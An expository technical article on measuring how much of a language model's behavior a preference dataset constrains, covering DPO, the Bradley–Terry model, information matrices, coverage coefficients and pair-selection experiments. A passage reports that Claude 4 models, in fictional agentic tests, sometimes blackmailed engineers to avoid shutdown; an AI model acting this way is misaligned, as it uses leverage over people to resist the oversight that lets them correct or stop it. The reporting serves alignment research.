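# Measuring how much of a model's behavior a preference dataset constrains

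## What is a preference dataset, and what would it mean for one to cover behavior?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts to a language model, each with two or more candidate responses and a label recording which response someone judged better. Developers use this data late in training, once the model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to shape behavior such as the tone it takes and which requests it refuses. Any dataset compares only some responses in some situations, and the model's behavior in other situations depends on how the training generalizes. Developers would like to know in advance how much of the model's behavior a given set of comparisons determines. Researchers have several ways of estimating this, which measure rather different things.

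### One pair, two ways of training on it

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests acknowledging the delay politely and supplies a short apology to copy. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The label favors the polite response. A prompt, two responses and a label make up a preference pair, and any way in which the two responses differ is a contrast. The contrasts in this pair include politeness, length, and whether the student gets a text to copy.

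The older way of using the pair has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the labels, usually on the assumption that the chance of a labeler choosing the polite reply is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. A difference of zero means a 50% chance, a difference of two about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

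$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response written by the model π, and *r* its score. The KL term measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, which is the model before preference training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The model is thus trained to earn high scores while staying close to the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

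The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. The model that maximizes the objective above has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward and put the result back into the logistic formula for the labels. That gives a loss to minimize on each pair directly:

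$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

with *y_w* the polite reply, *y_l* the curt one and σ the logistic function. In plain words: raise the polite reply, relative to the reference model, by more than the curt one. The push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

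The email pair affects other responses differently under the two methods. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores whatever the language model writes, so the pair can affect replies that nobody compared. The DPO loss contains only the two listed replies, and the probabilities of other replies to the student change as a side effect. Both methods also depend on the reference model. In theory, if the reward is the same for every response to a prompt, the exponential factor cancels and the best model for that prompt is the unchanged reference model. But real networks use the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt can shift the answers to another.

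### Three draws, three places for a gap

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probability distributions:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A,r_B\mid p)\cdot\Pr(y\mid r_A,r_B,p)$$

An annotator often writes the prompt *p*. A language model usually generates the candidate responses *r_A* and *r_B*, and a person or another model supplies the label *y*. In the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) divides the process into much the same steps and concludes that alignment is limited to the behaviors somebody sampled.

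The selection of prompts left a gap in the training of Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the great majority of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without agentic tool use. In fictional test scenarios where the model worked as an agent and called software tools on its own, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether the behavioral training had accidentally rewarded such conduct or whether it had spilled over from other parts of training, but concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Better alignment data lowered the blackmail rate, and later reinforcement learning did not raise it again. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since better data might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

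Gaps that come from how responses were sampled are harder to notice, because the prompts look fine. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates produces only secular answers, labeling cannot reveal this difference between users. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response leaning toward traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four responses together that represent diverse values, so the models could write such answers but rarely did by default.

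*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many different models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the label favors this second answer. It was correct, since Ramaphosa had held the office since 2018, but it was also longer and more cautious. We can't tell from a single label which of these qualities the annotator cared about. Other pairs are needed to separate them, and there are formal conditions for when a set of pairs does so.

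Labels can also be unreliable. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five open DPO datasets, and in four of them it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Some of the disagreement must be the reward model's own error, and some pairs are nearly identical. Still, the direction of the preference is in doubt for many pairs.

Movva and colleagues call a contrast that occurs in the dataset a measurable preference, because labels could reveal something about it. If the contrast predicts which response the labelers chose, they call it an expressed preference. They list contrasts using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks differences between texts into nameable features. The first two draws alone determine what is measurable, so a developer can check it before paying for any labels.

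### Behavior space has no natural unit

A model's behavior space is the set of situations it may encounter, together with the ways it could respond in each. A dataset's coverage is how much of that space the data represents, so any claim about coverage requires specifying the space.

People group the texts in this space into kinds of behavior, because any dataset covers essentially none of the possible strings of text. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Zeng and colleagues, so a response of just ten tokens has about 10^51 possible forms. Measuring coverage of these strings would also be useless, because most are gibberish and many of the rest are rewordings of one another. How to group the texts is a choice. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about diversity, which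 has the same problem. One can sort texts by existing labels such as topic, let an algorithm cluster them, or treat every text as its own category. Some properties do not divide cleanly into categories; dialects, for example, shade into each other.

Measured coverage depends on which values are listed and how many preference pairs each one needs to count as covered. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started with 211 values that other researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, and kept 66 that were concrete, testable and distinct. They then searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one response clearly followed a given value better than the other. They were able to assemble 4,000 such pairs each for 49 of the 66 values, and dropped the other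 17. By that standard, the public data covers 74% of the list. A threshold of 400 pairs might have let more values in, and nobody knows what the figure would be for the original 211.

How to weight situations is a separate choice. Suppose a dataset has plenty of pairs for chat and none for tool use, and 95 of every 100 conversations with the finished model are chat. The dataset covers 95% of the model's situations if they are weighted by traffic, and half if chat and tool use are weighted equally. Coverage may be well below half if situations are weighted by how much damage a mistake can do, since a model with tools can send the blackmail email. None of these weightings is wrong, so a coverage figure does not mean much unless the description and weighting are stated.

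### Size, diversity, coverage and constraint

People often confuse four properties of a dataset. Size is the number of pairs. Diversity is how much the texts differ from one another. Coverage, unlike diversity, can only be defined relative to a target. Constraint is how much the data, under a given training method, narrows what the trained model can do in a situation. Developers ultimately want constraint, and a high value on any of the other three does not guarantee it.

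Adding more pairs to a preference dataset doesn't make it more diverse if they all cover the same kind of task. Code-Preference-Pairs, one of five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues studied, contains only programming tasks. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the model's score on a coding test from 58% to 71% but lowered its score on a set of science questions from 55% to 45%. The researchers also built a mixture from all five datasets, selecting for quality and a range of tasks. This mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and did better on key benchmarks.

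PRISM has high diversity but low coverage. Its responses come from 21 models, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open preference dataset. Yet standard alignment methods, including DPO, struggled to learn a preference for traditional values from its responses. Movva and colleagues found that the responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. These are not contrasts between traditional and other values. Asking one model for deliberately different answers worked better than sampling independently from all 21.

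A dataset can cover a behavior well but constrain it weakly, as refusals show. Movva and colleagues compared HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, with LMArena, where members of the public vote between models. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. In LMArena, refusing the user's request lowers it by 31 points. Developers commonly mix datasets, and a mixture of these two would have thousands of pairs about refusal with conflicting preferences. The conflict may be only partial, since some of the refusals that LMArena users voted against may have been refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers relabeled the harmful LMArena examples, safety on a standard test of reward models improved by 37%, even though the prompts and responses, and therefore the coverage, stayed the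 same.

Training can also change a behavior that appears nowhere in the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models with DPO on a single prompt, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the other. In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. This can happen because the loss falls whenever the gap between the two listed answers widens, even if both become less likely and other answers gain probability. The pair therefore changed the probability of "Yes" a lot without constraining it. In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals over others, and its refusal rate on unsafe prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out pairs whose two responses were too similar, as measured from the model's internal representations,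 prevented this drop. These experiments used 2024 models and a plain version of DPO, but that loss is still calculated the same way.

Training can also have good side effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chat transcripts in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The transcripts were demonstrations rather than preference pairs, and the model took no actions in them. Misconduct in agentic tests still fell as much as it had with roughly 28 times more data closely resembling the tests. Counting the transcripts by type of situation would have shown no coverage of agentic behavior. Song's principle that alignment is limited to sampled behaviors therefore seems too strong as a claim about what training can change, though it seems right about what we can learn from labels. Liu, Bhatia and their coauthors call the wider effect alignment generalization, meaning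 the change that training on one value causes in others.

### The estimators

Some estimators work before anyone has labeled a pair, and others require a trained model. The coverage coefficient in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) bounds how many times more likely any response can be under a target model than under the model that supplied the data. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts them to DPO pairs. Influence functions also need a target. For example, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a validation set that favors concise answers to find the pairs that teach wordiness. Researchers can also look for failures in the finished model without analyzing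 the dataset, as Anthropic did in summer 2026 with agents under controlled conditions.

| Estimator | Takes in | Puts out | Needs labels? | Needs a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information matrix | Contrasts in each pair, as numbers | Which directions of preference the data measures well | Only to estimate the current reward weights | A model that turns text into features |
| Coverage coefficient | Response probabilities under the data source and a target model | A bound on their ratio | No | The reference model, and a target or a limit on how far it may move |
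| Diversity score | Embeddings (vectors that place similar texts close together) | One number for variety | No | Only an embedding model |
| Features of response pairs | Differences between the two responses' embeddings | A list of contrasts, and which ones predict the choice | Only for expressed preferences | Only general-purpose models |
| Behavior taxonomy | The pairs and a structured list of behaviors | A count of pairs per entry | No, but someone must sort the pairs | No |
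| Influence function | Pairs, model gradients and a validation set | Each pair's estimated effect on the validation loss | Yes | Yes |
| Failure discovery | A trained model and test scenarios | Behaviors found by looking | No | Yes |

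## Which preferences does a set of comparisons determine?

The logistic assumption behind both reward models and DPO goes back to 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it for ranking things from paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r(x,y)*, and the chance that a labeler prefers *y* to *y′* is

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

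The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant *c(x)* to the score of every response to a prompt *x* does not change the predicted labels. No number of labels can therefore determine *c(x)*, which can differ between prompts.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable when several versions of it fit even infinite data. They point out that this is harmless if all the versions lead to the same outcome in the application. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt is harmless when training a language model, since the constant cancels when we rescale the probabilities, but it matters to a developer who compares scores between prompts, say to throw out every conversation below some cutoff. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends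 the point to whole domains. If labelers compare answers within each of two domains but never across them, the data gives no basis for comparing scores between the domains.

Comparisons can also determine how large a difference is, but only because labelers are inconsistent. If they choose one reply 88% of the time, the scores differ by two, but if they choose it every time, we learn only the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than noiseless ones, but they stress that this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on seeing each pair many times. Preference datasets often have a single label per pair, so in practice we have to estimate the sizes by pooling many different pairs.

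### Chains of comparisons

Suppose there are four possible replies to the student with the late assignment, A to D. Labelers compare A with B a thousand times and C with D a thousand times. We learn a lot about each pair, but we still don't know whether A is better than C, because adding ten points to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the predictions for either pair. Comparing B with C would link the two pairs.

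Statisticians draw a set of comparisons as a graph, with a point for each item and a line for each compared pair. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the graph is connected, because otherwise the data does not determine the scores. They also show that accuracy depends on the shape of the connected graph. With *d* items and *n* comparisons, the squared error of the estimated scores is at best proportional to *d*²/*n*. Comparing every pair of items achieves this, as does comparing every item with one central item. A barbell, which has many comparisons within each of two groups but a single link between them, has an error of at least order *d*³/*n* in the worst case. Doubling the number of items then requires at least eight times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, instead of four.

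Preference data is much more fragmented than a barbell graph, because labelers normally compare responses to the same prompt. The training split of HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs. If a model gave each response its own score, the pairs would form 160,800 separate two-point graphs, and no label would affect the prediction for any other pair. Some collection methods narrow the graph even within a prompt. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) analyzes pipelines that sample *N* responses and keep extreme ones. When the best is paired with the worst, the graph shrinks toward a single edge as *N* grows, and comparisons among middling responses become rare.

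Anything a dataset determines beyond its own pairs therefore depends on what the model shares between responses.

### Features and the information matrix

The simplest form of sharing is a linear reward, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, θ·φ(*x,y*). The features φ(*x,y*) are a list of numbers describing the response, and the weights θ are the same for all prompts. For a pair with feature difference *z* = φ(*x,y*) − φ(*x,y′*), the probability that the labeler prefers *y* is σ(θ·*z*). Liu and colleagues observe that learning the reward is then logistic regression on feature differences, and that labels can determine θ only in the directions spanned by those differences.

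The information matrix collects these directions. It is the sum over all pairs of the outer product of *z* with itself:

$$M=\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

For any unit vector *v*, *v*ᵀ*Mv* is the sum of (*v*·*z*)² over the pairs, which is their total squared difference along *v*. The eigenvectors of *M* are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is this total for its direction. A large eigenvalue means that many pairs differ along the direction, or a few differ strongly, so the data constrains the weight along it well. An eigenvalue of zero means that no pair differs along the direction, so we could change θ along it by any amount without changing any predicted label.

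Take three features, warmth, accuracy and refusal, and four pairs with differences (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (0,1,0) and (1,−1,0). In the second pair, for example, the first response is both warmer and more accurate. The products of warmth and accuracy in the second and fourth pairs cancel, which leaves

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0. When labelers are close to evenly split, the standard error of a weight is about 2/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. For warmth and accuracy, the standard error is 1.15, which is poor. If we collect a thousand labels on each of the four pairs, the first two eigenvalues rise to 3,000 and the standard error of those two weights falls to about 0.04. The third eigenvalue stays at 0, so the labels are still compatible with any weight on refusal, from strongly positive to strongly negative.

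Adding one pair with difference (0,0,1) changes the last eigenvalue to 1. Refusal becomes a measurable preference in the sense of the previous section, but it is still poorly measured. With only one label on refusal, plain maximum likelihood would push the weight toward plus or minus infinity, because nothing in the data contradicts that label.

The pair about the South African president from the previous section shows a different kind of zero. The preferred answer was correct, longer and more cautious, so with those three features the difference is (1,1,1). Its matrix has eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0, so the pair measures only the sum of the three weights. A set of pairs determines all the weights of a linear reward when it has as many linearly independent differences as there are weights. Here that means three pairs, with no difference a linear combination of the others.

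*M* is a slight simplification. The exact information in a pair is *zz*ᵀ multiplied by *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the probability of one of the two labels. A pair that labelers decide the same way 98% of the time carries about a thirteenth as much information as an evenly split one. Calculating this weight requires an estimate of θ, and therefore some labels. However, reweighting the pairs cannot turn a zero eigenvalue of *M* into a positive one.

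### From well-measured weights to good behavior

An unmeasured direction causes a problem only when the responses available to the trained model differ along it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with only two possible responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Their difference is (0,1), so comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature. That weight isn't needed to choose between them, because both responses have the same amount of that feature.

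Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the estimated weights, but they measure the error with the information matrix itself, so errors count most along well-measured directions. The bound shrinks as 1/√*n*, but it doesn't limit errors along the zero directions because they don't count towards it at all.

They also prove that good estimates in this sense can still produce a bad model. In a problem with only four responses, a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons above one. If labelers have rarely compared a response, its score may be far too high by chance, and the policy may pick it because of that error. They analyze a remedy called pessimism, which subtracts more from a response's score when the data measures its features less well. In the same four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss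 after *n* comparisons shrinks as 1/√*n*. Pessimism also needs less coverage, since the data only has to measure the features of the best policy's responses relative to some common baseline.

Exact pessimism is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a substitute, because it keeps the model near responses that the reference model already gives. The KL penalty is cruder than subtracting a separate penalty for each direction, because a response can be quite likely under the reference model and still differ from the alternatives in a way that no labeler ever judged. The coverage coefficient measures whether the data covers the trained model's own responses.

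We can also use the matrix to choose what to label next. Zhu and colleagues propose labeling the pair that maximizes *z*ᵀ(*M*+λI)⁻¹*z*, where I is the identity matrix and λ is now a small constant that makes the inverse exist. With λ = 0.01 and our four original pairs, another warmth pair (1,0,0) scores 0.33 and the refusal pair (0,0,1) scores 100.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The purpose of reducing uncertainty about the reward is to improve the aligned model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives an efficient way of choosing pairs for reward learning but leaves open how the reward model's accuracy affects the aligned model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) work out this connection for DPO in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*.

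Han and colleagues start from the premise that responses are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive, so a developer can generate many responses to each prompt and pay for labels on only some of the possible pairs. They describe the choice of pairs as a sampling design *D*, a list of probabilities, one for every possible pair within a prompt. The developer draws *n* pairs from *D*, has people label them, and trains a model with DPO. A design is good if the trained model does well on the original objective *J*, the true reward minus the KL penalty.

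How well it does depends on two matrices. The first, *M_D*, is the average information per comparison. It is computed from the gradient of DPO's implicit reward difference with respect to the model's parameters, which is β*z* when the features are linear. The second, *F*, is the Fisher information of the model's own response distribution. With linear features, it measures how much the features vary among the model's responses to the same prompt. If they vary a lot along some direction, an error in that direction's weight changes the model's behavior a lot.

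The proof first shows that the shortfall in *J* is, up to constant factors, the squared error in the parameters weighted by *F*. It then shows that DPO's squared error is roughly the inverse of *M_D* divided by *n*. Together these give, with high probability and for large enough *n*,

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi_n)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F\,M_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where π\* is the best possible model, π̂ₙ the trained one, *C* a constant, and † an inverse that leaves zero eigenvalues at zero. When both matrices are diagonal, the trace is a sum over directions of how much the direction matters divided by how well the design measures it. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Averaged over a range of possible true parameters, no estimator, however clever, can have a smaller shortfall than a constant times the same trace over *n*. The design therefore matters only through this one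 number, apart from the constants.

They choose the *D* that minimizes the trace. Both matrices depend on the ideal parameters, which nobody knows, so they calculate the matrices at the reference model's parameters instead. They prove that this makes the result worse by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far the ideal model is from the reference model.

In the three-feature example, suppose that all five pairs are available and the model's responses vary equally and independently in warmth, accuracy and refusal. Sampling the five pairs equally gives a trace of 8.33 (leaving β out). The best design under the rule puts 29% of the labels on each of the two mixed pairs, 41% on the refusal pair, and none on the two pairs that differ in warmth alone or accuracy alone. This lowers the trace to 5.83, so the developer needs 30% fewer labels for the same guarantee.

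The example also shows a weakness of the rule for safety work. If the variance in refusal among the model's responses is only a hundredth of the variance in warmth, the best share for the refusal pair drops to about 7%. Because the objective is an average over prompts and responses, the rule gives a small share to anything the reference model rarely does, even if it would be very harmful. A developer could correct for this by giving dangerous situations more weight in the prompt distribution, but would have to identify those situations first.

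A low trace also doesn't prove good coverage. The inverse in the formula ignores zero eigenvalues, so the four original pairs alone have a trace of 2.67, lower than that of any design that includes refusal. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the design measures every direction in which some candidate pair differs, and that the true parameters vary only in those directions. In the language-model experiments, Han and colleagues add a small constant to the matrix before inverting it, so an unmeasured direction adds a lot to the trace if the candidates vary along it. Neither the assumption nor the constant helps if no candidate pair contains the relevant contrast.

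### The experiments

Han and colleagues began with synthetic tasks, where they knew the true reward. They compared four designs: the ideal one, the practical one based on the reference model, uniform sampling, and sampling in proportion to each response's probability under the reference model. In a task with a separate score for every response, the practical design did almost as well as the ideal one and much better than the other two. Uniform sampling improved with more labels but needed more of them. Sampling in proportion to probability worked badly and hardly improved with more labels. A second task with linear features gave a similar ranking. These results count against the natural habit of labeling whatever the model usually writes, which amounts to sampling in proportion to probability.

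They then trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, using the IMDb dataset and a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first experiment, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the resulting pairs, with the first 175 pairs as the baseline. In the second, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt, with the first two responses as the baseline. They trained at seven values of β from 0.05 to 5, and repeated the first experiment 30 times and the second 80 times. In both, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than the baseline did.

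The largest test used the open model Pythia-2.8B and the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. The researchers reduced the model's internal representation of each response to 128 dimensions, calculated the design, and trained on 80,400 or 96,480 selected pairs (50% or 60% of the pool). GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts with the responses that HH-RLHF's labelers had preferred. At both training set sizes and all three sampling temperatures (0.25, 0.7 and 1.0), models trained on selected pairs beat the preferred responses more often than models trained on the same number of pairs from the start of the dataset.

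The IMDb result is fairly convincing because the prompts and responses were drawn at random, so taking the first ones is equivalent to choosing at random. The baseline in the HH-RLHF test is weaker. If the file groups similar conversations together, its first half could be unrepresentative, and some of the gain would come from mixing the data rather than from the information matrix. A win rate on 500 prompts also has a standard error of about two percentage points, although the difference was in the same direction in all six comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect. None of these experiments looked at behaviors missing from the pool, so they are evidence that the matrix helps to pick informative pairs, but not that it predicts what the finished model will do elsewhere.

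### Large networks learn their own features

Zhu and colleagues treat the features as fixed and known, but mention in a footnote that developers also train them, so the matrix depends on where in the network we calculate it. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs can easily cover all 4,096 directions to some extent. But if we count every parameter of Pythia-2.8B as a direction, the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF can cover at most 0.006% of them.

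Neither figure is the share of behavior that the data constrains. Both can understate that share because many parameter directions barely affect what the model writes. They can also overstate it, since a pair about politeness may differ slightly along whatever direction the model uses for refusal, which makes the eigenvalue positive even if no labeler ever saw a refusal. If the features change during training, the matrix changes too, so the one calculated at the reference model describes only models close to it.

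In a linear model, gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged along a zero direction, because it moves them only along the feature differences in the data. In our example, the weight for refusal stays at its starting value, so the model would keep whatever preference for or against refusal it had before preference training. This isn't guaranteed in a large network, where training can also change the features, which can change that preference.

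Shared parameters are also why preference training works on new prompts. To a first approximation, a training step on one pair changes the model's preference on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, so the step has no effect if the gradients are perpendicular. Influence functions use a related matrix to estimate such effects for chosen behaviors. Through shared parameters, two responses can constrain each other even when no chain of comparisons connects them, which might be part of why ethical advice in chat reduced Claude's misconduct as an agent.

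A linear reward can extend a preference to situations where people may not hold it. Suppose all the pairs that differ in warmth come from conversations about bereavement. A linear reward has one weight for warmth, so the matrix will show warmth as well measured everywhere, including in code review. If we split the feature into warmth in condolences and warmth in code review, the second has an eigenvalue of zero on the same data. Until the comparisons include both situations, they can't settle whether these are one preference or two, and someone has to decide.

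Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about agents. Comparisons of short stretches of behavior do not constrain the reward at all for transitions that are impossible in the training environment, so the labels give no guidance on those transitions if the agent moves to an environment where they can happen. If the agent can reach very different situations in the two environments, they write, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize one way rather than another.

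Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, tested whether such a measure is informative on real data. Their connectivity degree measures how much two candidate reward functions disagree on the training pairs relative to how much they differ on the responses we care about, in the worst case over all such functions. For linear features this is a smallest eigenvalue, and for separate scores it is the eigenvalue that Shah and colleagues use for graphs. They trained a linear reward on each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each and fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. They also measured the margin, the typical gap between the scores of two responses, because two responses are easier to rank correctly when the gap is large.

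| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The two datasets that emphasize safety have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy, and SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy. In simulations with small neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues found that low connectivity consistently accompanied poor accuracy, while high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. The measure seems more useful for identifying datasets that will give poor accuracy than for confirming that a dataset will give good accuracy, though four datasets and one test set are limited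 evidence.

### When the labels don't fit the model

The information matrix *M* contains no labels, so it would be the same if every labeler had tossed a coin. Large eigenvalues therefore mean precise measurement only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, the mixture of HH-RLHF and LMArena from the previous section would give refusal a large eigenvalue despite its conflicting labels, and training would precisely estimate an average attitude toward refusal that neither group of labelers may hold.

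Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the labels, training converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to them, giving the most weight to the pairs that people compared most often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the learned preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the labels fit the model and 6.6 when they did not. Extra data brought the scores closer to the same target in both cases but could not remove the remaining error. The researchers suggest being suspicious of datasets in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the model fits most naturally when the two responses are produced independently.

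Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those were ratings rather than comparisons, and many comparisons have a clearly better answer, so the problem is probably smaller for ordinary questions. It is probably worst for contested values, where developers would most like to know what they have trained.

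Modeling the labelers more realistically also requires more information, so a dataset that determines a preference under the plain Bradley–Terry model may not determine it under a more realistic one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for labelers who overlook things and fall back on defaults. With suitable defaults, any set of rewards can then reproduce the observed choices, and neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind can resolve this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons no longer determine the scale of the rewards if the model learns how variable each response's score is. Adding two absolute judgments per response, on whether it clears a lower and a higher bar, makes the scale determinable again. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) finds that when raters may be unreliable or adversarial, comparisons alone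 may not distinguish the true ranking from its reverse.

### What effective rank can tell

The rank and the effective rank each summarize the information matrix in one number. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It can overstate how much the data constrain, because a direction with one label counts as much as a direction with thousands. The effective rank gives weak directions less weight. One simple version, also called the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For our first four pairs it is 2, and adding the refusal pair raises it to 2.58. If we have a thousand labels on each of the four pairs and one on refusal, the rank is 3 but the effective rank is 2.0. The effective rank describes this dataset better, because nearly all the labels fall on two directions.

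A low effective rank is a useful sign that a large dataset repeats the same few contrasts, but it does not show which contrasts are missing. To identify those, we have to look at the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues and find responses that differ along them. When the features come from the network itself, these eigenvectors may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

The effective rank also depends on units. If we measure warmth on a scale with ten times as many points, the eigenvalues of the first four pairs become 300, 3 and 0, and the effective rank drops from 2 to 1.02, even though the data hasn't changed. Connectivity and the trace of Han and colleagues avoid this problem, at least when the data measures every direction, because each compares the information in the pairs with the variation among a stated set of responses, and changing the units affects both equally. They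 are therefore better for comparing datasets, as long as the developer can say which responses matter. All of these measures leave out any behavior that the features do not represent. Our three-feature matrix has no row for blackmail, so its rank could be 3, the maximum, even if the pairs contained no information about blackmail.

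## Does the data reach the responses the trained model will give?

The information matrix shows how well a dataset measures the differences within a stated set of responses. The responses that matter most are those the trained model will write, but nobody can label them in advance because they depend on the training. Developers label responses from one model, often the reference model, and training then moves the new model toward different responses, which is a case of distribution shift.

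In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model, which predicts the better of two responses, on a fixed dataset and used its judgments to train a language model. A larger preference model supplied the correct answers in place of people. As training moved the language model's responses away from the dataset, the smaller preference model became less accurate.

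### A ratio of probabilities

The coverage coefficient measures the shift as a ratio. If μ is the source of the labeled responses and π is the trained model, the coefficient is

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where *x* ranges over the prompts in use and *y* over all possible responses.

Suppose the source gives a certain reply 0.1% of the time and the trained model gives it 20% of the time, a ratio of 200. A developer who samples 10,000 responses from the source gets about ten examples of this reply, although it will make up a fifth of what users see. The ratio also limits how much a reward model's average error can grow after the shift. If its squared error averages 0.01 over the labeled responses and all of that error falls on the rare reply, the squared error on that reply is 10. The average over the trained model's responses is then 2, which is 200 times the original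 average.

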